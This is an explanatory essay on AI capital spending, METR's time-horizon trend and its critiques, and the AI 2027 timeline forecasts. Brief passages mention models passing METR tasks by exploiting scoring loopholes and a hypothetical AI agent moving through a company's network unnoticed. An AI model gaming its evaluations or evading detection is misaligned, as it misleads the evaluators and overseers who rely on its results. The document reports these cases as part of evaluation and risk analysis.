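Capital spending cannot grow faster than the economy for ever. If spending is now a share *s* of US output, grows at a rate *g* a year, and output grows at a rate *h*, the share after *n* years is

s × ((1 + g) / (1 + h))ⁿ

US output is about $32 trillion in 2026, and it might grow 5% a year including inflation. The four companies' $730 billion is 2.3% of that, up from less than 1% in 2024, so their spending has already passed 2%. The dates for 5% and 10% depend on the growth rate:

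| Yearly growth in spending | Passes 5% of output | Passes 10% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 84%, as in the third quarter of 2026 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 71%, the average since 2024 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 37%, as if spending reached $1 trillion in 2027 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 20% | 2032 | 2038 |

Starting from the five companies' $828 billion changes each of these dates by at most a year. The share is only a rough measure, because the companies build some of their data centres abroad and spend some of the money on other things. About a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter went to businesses other than its cloud division.

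A share of 5% would be very high, but British railway companies spent roughly 7% of national income in 1847, at the height of the railway boom and shortly before it collapsed. At 10%, four companies would be spending around 70% as much as all American businesses now invest in buildings, equipment and software. Unless AI itself greatly increases output, their spending therefore has to grow more slowly than it has recently by about 2030.

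If spending growth slowed from 71% to 37% a year, the four companies would still spend $6.8 trillion from 2027 to 2030, more than three times what they have spent on capital in their entire history. An assessor who correctly predicted this slowdown could therefore still be badly wrong to predict that compute would stop increasing.

### Power, memory and local opposition

Practical obstacles may slow construction before the money runs out. Epoch AI identified electric power as the tightest limit on training runs in 2030. Anthropic alone has committed to up to five gigawatts of Amazon's AI chips, which would need roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers had not delivered data-centre capacity on time.

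Memory chips could run short as well. Suppose AI companies already take half of the available memory. If their demand grew 71% in a year while production stayed flat, they would take about 86% of it, and makers of phones and computers would have to compete for the rest. New memory factories would ease the shortage, but they take years to build.

Some towns do not want any data centres. Opponents cite higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Developers can build elsewhere, so local opposition is more likely to delay construction and make it more expensive than to set a firm limit on it. If many places reject data centres, sites will become harder to find.

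Not all of these obstacles reduce spending. A late data centre postpones it, but a memory shortage raises prices, so spending can grow while the amount of compute barely changes.

### From money to risk

The simplest argument from investment to risk is that money buys compute and compute makes models more capable. This argument is weaker when prices rise, because the same money buys less compute. The cost of renting an H100 chip had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but Todd found that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. If prices rise 30%, 71% more spending buys only about 32% more compute. Companies also need much of that compute to serve customers, and some of the money pays for buildings that are years from completion. Meta, for example, will not start leasing two data centres it has helped to finance, in Texas and Louisiana, until 2028 and 2029.

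Investment may also show what well-informed people expect. Executives who put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI presumably believe it will become far more useful. But a company can invest heavily in something it thinks will probably fail. Suppose it gives AI a 20% chance of earning $2 trillion and otherwise expects to earn nothing. The average return is $400 billion, so spending $300 billion makes sense despite an 80% chance of losing it all.

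Herding weakens this evidence further. Executives have a reason to copy their rivals, because overspending along with everyone else will look like bad luck, while holding back and missing the boom may lose them the whole business. Five large budgets may therefore be little better evidence than one. Some of the demand is also circular. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic, and part of the money they invest returns to them when Anthropic rents their computers. Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much demand would exist without the investment.

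Another argument is that investment intensifies racing, in which developers skimp on safety work for fear that a rival will get ahead. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Commitments that large give a company a strong reason to release new models quickly. But a shortage of money can create the same pressure. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it planned, and has had trouble raising another $20 billion. A disappointing quarter could push it to rush its next model, while a company with more cash could wait. Investment figures alone are therefore not enough to tell whether racing is getting worse.

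A crash would probably slow the training of new models, because developers could not pay for larger runs. Existing models would remain as capable as before, and anyone who had downloaded a copy could keep using it after its developer went bankrupt. Bankrupt companies would also sell their chips cheaply, which could help small companies, universities and criminals. After a crash, an assessor could reasonably lower a forecast of future capability, but would have no reason to lower an estimate of what criminals can do with today's models.

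### The internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

Investors have relied on a mistaken growth rate before. In the late 1990s, telecommunications executives and journalists often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim was closely associated with UUNET, which belonged to the telephone company WorldCom and was the largest operator of internet backbones (the main long-distance links). The US Department of Commerce included the claim in *The Emerging Digital Economy* in April 1998. Doubling every 100 days means growing more than twelvefold a year. By coincidence, OpenAI reported almost the same rate for training compute twenty years later.

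Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at the telephone company AT&T, checked the claim in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998). They combined network operators' published traffic figures with estimates based on line capacity and how heavily customers used the lines. The claim had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic on American backbones rose from about 16 terabytes a month to about 1,500, doubling about every 110 days. During those two years, the government handed the backbone over to private companies and the web reached the general public. Before and after that period, traffic had only about doubled each year.

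Their later estimates put traffic at between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000. If it had kept doubling every 100 days from the end of 1996, it would have reached about 37 million terabytes a month, more than a thousand times as much. People had extrapolated the growth rate of an exceptional period, as with Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

Telephone companies and new rivals laid fibre-optic cable across the United States to carry the traffic they expected, often along the same routes. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light through one fibre at once, which multiplied the capacity of existing cables. By 2001, analysts estimated that carriers were using less than 5% of the fibre. Prices collapsed, and Global Crossing, which had built an international network, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest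 bankruptcy in American history. The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

Internet traffic kept growing through the crash. Odlyzko estimates that it roughly quadrupled between the end of 2000 and the end of 2002, and it continued to grow for decades, though more slowly. Cheap capacity left over from the boom later helped new services such as online video. Someone who concluded in 2002 that the crash proved the internet was overrated would have misjudged its effects on society more badly than many of the investors who lost their money.

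AI in 2026 differs from the fibre boom in two ways that would affect a crash. Most of the fibre was idle, whereas AI developers are short of compute, and Anthropic pays extra to rent chips at short notice. This shortage is evidence against a glut today, though one could still appear when the data centres now under construction open. AI equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than fibre, which can last for decades. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for about six years. If the companies stopped buying chips in 2027, most of the surplus would therefore be gone by the early 2030s.

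## METR's time horizon trend

Risk assessors need to know what AI models can do, as well as how much compute and money go into developing them. The best-known chart of these capabilities, from the evaluation group METR, shows leading models' time horizons growing exponentially since 2019. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law and that campaigners used it to argue for slowing AI development. Critics have questioned nearly every step of the measurement, and METR's own staff share many of their doubts.

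### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from questions that take a person a few seconds to AI research problems that take a day or more. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, so every task needs a clear goal, such as training a classifier to a given accuracy.

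METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them, giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human time and uses an expert's estimate.

Next, evaluators give an AI model software tools and run it several times on every task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they also look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a loophole in the scoring. The time the AI takes does not count, though when it succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person.

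The results go into a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve of the chance of success against the logarithm of task length. Alexander Barry gives the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The regression finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, p is one half. Turning the formula round gives the task length for any other success rate:

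t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two readings imply a β of about 0.81, which fixes the rest of the curve:

| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
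| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 12½ hours | 20% |

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts at a task would give a 97% chance of at least one success. With GPT-5's actual results, retrying would hardly raise the share of tasks solved above two-thirds.

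Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and draws a straight line through the leading models. The slope gives the doubling time. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, which counts against some critics' suspicion that the logistic formula produces the exponential trend by itself. Nguyen and Fithian, who are otherwise critical, accept that the exponential growth is a finding rather than a product of the formula.

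### From a seven-month doubling to 3.6 months

In its first paper, in March 2025, METR used 170 tasks and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Extending this trend gave a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in about 2030. METR noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but the evidence for this came from only six models.

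METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks to 228, and those that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was about four months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, describes the change as a jump from 3.3-fold growth a year to about tenfold, although a doubling time of exactly four months would give eightfold growth.

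Models were already close to the limit of what the enlarged task set could measure. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, noted that METR had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so a model that solved nearly all of them might have had a horizon of two days or two weeks.

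In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the trend using much longer tasks. The doubling time was now 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The update also added open-ended tasks that require judgement, because automating AI research would require judgement too.

Models did much worse on these tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a growth rate can't be calculated from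 two verbal ratings, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

One likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward after each attempt. A program can immediately check whether code runs or a sum is right, but finding out whether a new research direction was a good choice may take months.

### A small set of tasks, partly public

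The original set had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, and the time horizons of the best models of 2025 were passing through that range. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows the effect of having so few tasks. The model succeeded in nearly 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, which suggests a horizon of more than an hour. But it failed all of the roughly six tasks of two to four hours, mostly cybersecurity contests, and this lowered its estimated horizon to 59 minutes. If it had solved one or two of them, the estimate would have been noticeably longer.

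The shortage was due to cost. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, said in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) that METR had made as few tasks as possible and had still spent more than $150,000.

METR's error bars reflect the small number of tasks. Its analysts redraw the tasks and attempts at random many times, refit the curve each time and report the range that contains 95% of the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), Kwa says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, another LessWrong post, argues that the ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially,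 although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. The chart is therefore a poor way to rank models with similar scores. Kwa agrees, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Another criticism is that developers can find out what is in the test. METR has published descriptions of many of its tasks, and about 15% of the tasks are fully public, including all five from RE-Bench, a collection of AI research problems. A developer could commission similar tasks for training. It might do so without intending to cheat, because developers already want to sell models that are good at cybersecurity and machine learning.

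Barry left out the public tasks to test whether they affected the results. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the RE-Bench problems, where Opus 4.6 had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon estimate. But his check would not detect training on close imitations of the private tasks.

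### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks include everything a newcomer needs in the instructions, require no negotiation with colleagues, and have answers that a program can check. In most jobs, by contrast, people rely on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a competent outsider. Someone who already knows the project might finish much sooner.

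This makes the horizon look longer than it would be in ordinary work. METR's first paper found that models did worse on messier tasks, and a later METR study found that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. Horizons also differ between fields. Kwa reports that they are about the same for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

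The method may not work at all in some fields, because it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. OpenAI built a test called SWE-Lancer from paid freelance programming jobs and found that models did at least as well on the expensive jobs, although higher-priced jobs should usually take longer. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

METR replies that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, even where they are much shorter. Nathan Witkin, who wrote a long critique of the chart, argues in a comment at Transformer that the tests in those fields have the same flaws. He says their makers often guess how long tasks take people, use similarly unrealistic tasks and choose skills that developers are training for. If he is right, the other trends do not independently confirm METR's trend.

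Witkin's last point applies to the growth rate as well as the level. If developers train mostly on work a program can check, models will improve faster on checkable tests than on everything else. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. The difference in level is already large. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own staff's work and 41 times as long as Google's.

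### Disputes about the 80% horizon

Under the logistic formula, a few careless failures on very short tasks can lengthen a strong model's estimated time horizon. A steep curve implies that such a model will almost never fail these tasks, so the failures lead the regression to fit a flatter curve. For a model near the top of the range, few long tasks constrain the other end of the curve, so flattening it moves the 50% point toward longer tasks.

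Barry demonstrated this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. When he fitted other reasonable curves to the real results, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35%, and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. Most of these changes were within METR's error bars.

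Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached the opposite conclusion about the 80% figures, which he thinks are about ten times too high. He points out that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of solving an easy one-hour task, 80% for a typical one and 25% for a hard one. Its chance on one of the three picked at random is only 68%, because the hard task lowers the average much more than the easy one raises it. To reach 80% on a random task, the model would need shorter tasks. At 50%, the two effects cancel, so the headline 50% horizon is unaffected.

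Moss built a statistical model that estimates how much task difficulty varies. It put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at about 110 minutes for a typical task but 5 minutes for a random one. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

Kwa and another METR statistician replied in the comments that METR's curve already reflects some of this variation, because it is fitted to all the tasks of each length, including the hard ones. Moss agreed that he had been wrong to describe METR's figure as the horizon for a typical task, but he did not concede that the figure was right. The statistician had built a model similar to Moss's, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He thought the difference might come from tasks whose length was only an expert's estimate. If an expert guesses one hour for a task that takes five, the task will look unusually hard for its length, and Moss's model will treat the error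 as a real difference in difficulty.

This is a good reason to doubt the tenfold correction, but it does not show that METR's number is right. Estimates of the same model's 80% horizon run from 5 minutes to well over an hour, depending on how the analyst treats errors in the human times. Better data on those times would help more than another formula, because at the time of the exchange people had been timed on only about five of the 30 longest tasks. The even longer tasks added in November 2026 are harder to time.

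### Ten times longer but hardly harder

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. They used the results of 26 AI models on all 228 tasks. As in the marking of standardised exams, they estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. In simplified form, the relationship is

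log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where α is the model's ability and f converts the length of a task into its difficulty. METR's formula makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend wherever the data required.

The curve relating task length to difficulty for AI was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult than one of a few minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

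The bend was tested by dividing the tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the generation of GPT-4. The two methods gave nearly the same answer for the strongest models.

A straight line is still a reasonable summary over the whole range. In *BRIDGE* (2026), a similar analysis of METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their ability scores without converting them into minutes, and after rescaling, the scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of rising ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

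The finding matters more for longer tasks. Nobody knows whether f stays straight beyond 30 hours. If a two-month project is barely harder for AI than a two-week one, a small improvement in ability could raise horizons from weeks to months. If long projects require new skills, such as working with other people, horizons could stall even as models continue to improve.

### Why the growth rate survives these errors

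An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. If METR's horizons were all twice as long as they should be, the doubling time would still be correct.

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by varying the human times. METR treats each task's length as exact and ignores people who tried and failed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a failed six-hour attempt is evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Moss, using a different method, estimated the doubling time at 4.3 months, close to METR's figure at the time.

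For a forecaster, a constant error in the horizons changes *when* models reach a given length, and it matters less the faster the growth:

| Error in all horizons | Change in date if they double every 7 months | Change in date if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2.3-fold | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10-fold | 23 months | 12 months |

Errors that grow with task length are more serious. Suppose horizons appear to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling four times at a rate of once every four months. If the longest tasks actually take half as long as METR estimates, the final horizon is 8 hours, so horizons doubled only three times and each doubling took more than five months.

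Kwa argues that such errors can't have much effect on the trend since 2019, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. He is less sure about the recent acceleration, which depends on long tasks whose lengths METR has mostly had to estimate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a bias in the other direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short and the true growth would be faster than measured. Testing this would require data on who did which task, which he has asked METR to provide.

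### Using the trend in a risk assessment

The evidence supports using METR's trend as a growth rate for technical work that a program can check. Time horizons on such work have recently doubled about every four months, and no reanalysis has brought that estimate close to the original seven months. A developer can use the rate to decide how often to repeat its tests.

The trend is much less useful for dating a particular harm. An assessor might believe that an attack on a power company would take a skilled person 167 hours, and want to know when AI could succeed at it half the time. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in May 2026, it will reach 167 hours in May 2027. Using the ends of the interval around the 16-hour estimate moves that date to as early as about November 2026 or as late as about August 2027. Even if a date in that range is right,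 it applies to tidy software tasks that take a person a month of work. A real attacker also has to avoid detection and cope with defenders who change their systems, and METR's tasks hardly test either.

The success rate that matters also depends on the use. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds more than 98% of the time. METR cannot measure horizons at 99%, which he estimates would require about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. A criminal who sends an AI agent against a hundred companies may profit if it breaks into only five, provided that the failures cost little and do not raise the alarm. The 50% horizon could therefore understate the danger of this kind of crime, but it would greatly overstate how far a hospital could trust the model to set drug doses.

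Doubling the time horizon also does not necessarily double the amount of human work an AI can take over, because its mistakes on longer projects may be fewer but harder to find and repair. An assessor can use the trend as a key risk indicator, a reason to review the steps of a risk model. To find out whether a new AI model can complete one of those steps, such as moving through a company's network unnoticed, the assessor needs to test it on that step.

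## AI 2027 and the S-curve paper: opposite curves from the same data

METR draws a straight line through the points on its logarithmic chart, which means that time horizons double at a steady rate. Others have drawn curves through the same points. The scenario *AI 2027* uses one that rises so steeply that horizons could become infinite by the end of 2028. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a curve that bends downwards and concluded that the steepest growth might already be over.

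### The model behind AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the near future. In the story, an AI company develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and uses it to speed up its own research, which soon produces AI far beyond human ability. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this, but their median dates were later, with Daniel Kokotajlo's at 2028 and Eli Lifland's at 2030.

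Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, explained where the dates came from. They defined a superhuman coder as AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but 30 times as fast. It must also be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

Their first method extends METR's trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and assumes a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figure for 2019 to 2025 and the faster growth since 2024. Each forecaster then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, while Lifland chose ten years because he expected METR's tasks to be much easier than real work of the same length at an AI company.

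For the shape of the curve, Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay the same, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. The model adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better AI systems than they release. It also speeds up progress as AI starts to help with research. After many runs with random values for the uncertain numbers, both forecasters' median forecasts fell in 2027.

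The second method is meant to account for the difference between benchmarks and real work. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human scores on RE-Bench, the collection of AI research problems that METR also uses. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that date by fitting an S-curve to past scores. They had to guess the curve's ceiling, and got a date in 2026. They then estimated how much more progress AI would need, in months at the speed of 2024. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

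| What AI would still have to learn | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large programs | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests and clear instructions | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Working fast and cheaply enough | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |
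| Sum | 42.5 | 74.6 |

The calendar time is shorter than these sums because the model assumes that AI speeds up research along the way. Lifland's median with this method was 2028, and FutureSearch's was 2032. The list is useful for showing what a benchmark leaves out, but most of the numbers are guesses. Lifland's 80% range for the third row ran from less than a month to almost four years.

### Why shrinking doubling times reach infinity

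If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months. When r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total never exceeds T / (1 − r). With a first doubling of 4.5 months and r = 0.9, the limit is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so a horizon that follows this curve from March 2025 becomes infinite in December 2028.

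| Doublings | 80% horizon, in working time | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 | 4 years | 67.5 | 36 |
| 20 | 130 years | 90 | 40 |
| 30 | 134,000 years | 135 | 43 |

On the accelerating curve, how capable a superhuman coder has to be barely affects when AI gets there. Lifland's requirement of ten years is about 80 times Jurkovic's. If the doubling time stays the same, AI meets Lifland's requirement 28 months after Jurkovic's. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the gap is less than eight months.

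The date depends heavily on the rate of shrinkage, which the original model fixed at 10%. At 5%, the horizon becomes infinite in September 2032, and at 15%, in September 2027. Yet after the first year, horizons would have grown 6.9-fold at 5% and 8.8-fold at 15%. METR's error bars for a single model are many times wider than that difference, so a year of results would hardly have helped to choose between the two dates.

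### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. One complaint was that the time the curve takes to reach infinity, T / (1 − r), does not depend on the starting horizon. If the best AI of March 2025 had managed only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, the curve would still have reached infinity in December 2028. Compared with a start of 15 minutes, it would have needed 36 more doublings to pass Jurkovic's requirement, but would have passed it only 15 months later.

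The forecasters replied in December 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They argued that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AI is rather than on the date, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Suppose the true horizon in March 2025 was a quarter of the estimate, or just under four minutes. The first doubling would then take 5.6 months instead of 4.5, and the modeled horizon would reach infinity almost 11 months later. This is a reasonable fix, but the original model didn't include it.

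titotal also found that the curves fitted past data poorly when extended backwards. Much of this came from a programming error. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway there, the figure should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Extended into the past, the faulty formula implied that early AI had made research slower than having no AI.

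Correcting the error delayed the median date by nine months. It also made the accelerating curve fit past horizons much better and the steady curve fit them worse. The forecasters attributed the better fit mostly to luck, because they had not compared the model with past data before publishing it.

The most important disagreement was about the curve's shape. titotal saw little justification for this particular curve, and the forecasters agreed that they had explained it badly. The first of their two arguments for acceleration is that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

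That conclusion follows, but it does not show when the acceleration starts. Growth could stay almost exponential until shortly before AI overtakes people everywhere. Lifland's own intuition was that the acceleration would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, but the formula applied it from 15 minutes onwards.

The second argument is that long projects have more skills in common than short tasks do. A two-minute task depends mostly on specialised knowledge, which differs from task to task. Long projects all require planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learns these skills for one long project can use them on many others. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks could therefore take less progress than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute ones. But developers have far fewer year-long projects than hour-long ones to use as training examples,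 which could make doublings harder as tasks get longer.

The corrections and improvements moved Lifland's median under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters pointed out that 30% is still a lot, and that everyone has to make some assumption about the date. Someone who enrols in law school is assuming that lawyers will still have work for many years. The need to assume something is a good reason to make forecasts, but a weaker reason to trust a complicated one, because every extra component adds a number that someone has to guess.

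### How the forecast moved back to 2027

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025 and began to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", a coding AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029. It had moved to mid-2028 by April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August. Lifland's median was still January 2030 in August.

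In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accepted much of the case against relying on time horizons. They wrote that it was unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagreed strongly about the acceleration. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

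Their simplest version assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would bring uplift to 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If uplift in August was only 1.2, the date moves to May 2029. An error in the starting point matters less here than the choice of curve did in the older model, but most of the evidence for the growth rate came from Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity.

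The same update found that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that events were five months ahead of the scenario. This second comparison used a different measure, how much AI was speeding up AI research. Its main evidence was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

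All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several calculations supported the forecast:

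| What they extrapolated | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Productivity gains reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, using only the runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

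The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the calculations use data from one company. The last row has another problem, because the forecasters kept only the runs that had predicted an acceleration as large as the one METR's report implied. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's, the full model had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance. If the model failed because its structure was wrong, those runs may be no better a guide to 2027 than the others. The authors looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

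Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group was right to move its dates earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, mostly disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. The company has probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Tadepalli adds that even clear evidence of automated AI research would not show how soon AI could beat experts in every field, because that step may depend on data from outside AI research. The evidence from Anthropic therefore supports the first part of the November forecast better than the second.

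### An S-curve through the same points

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data were equally compatible with growth levelling off. They took the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to their 50% horizons. The curve's turning point, where the horizon grows by the most minutes per month, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve, but the turning point of that curve lay far in the future.

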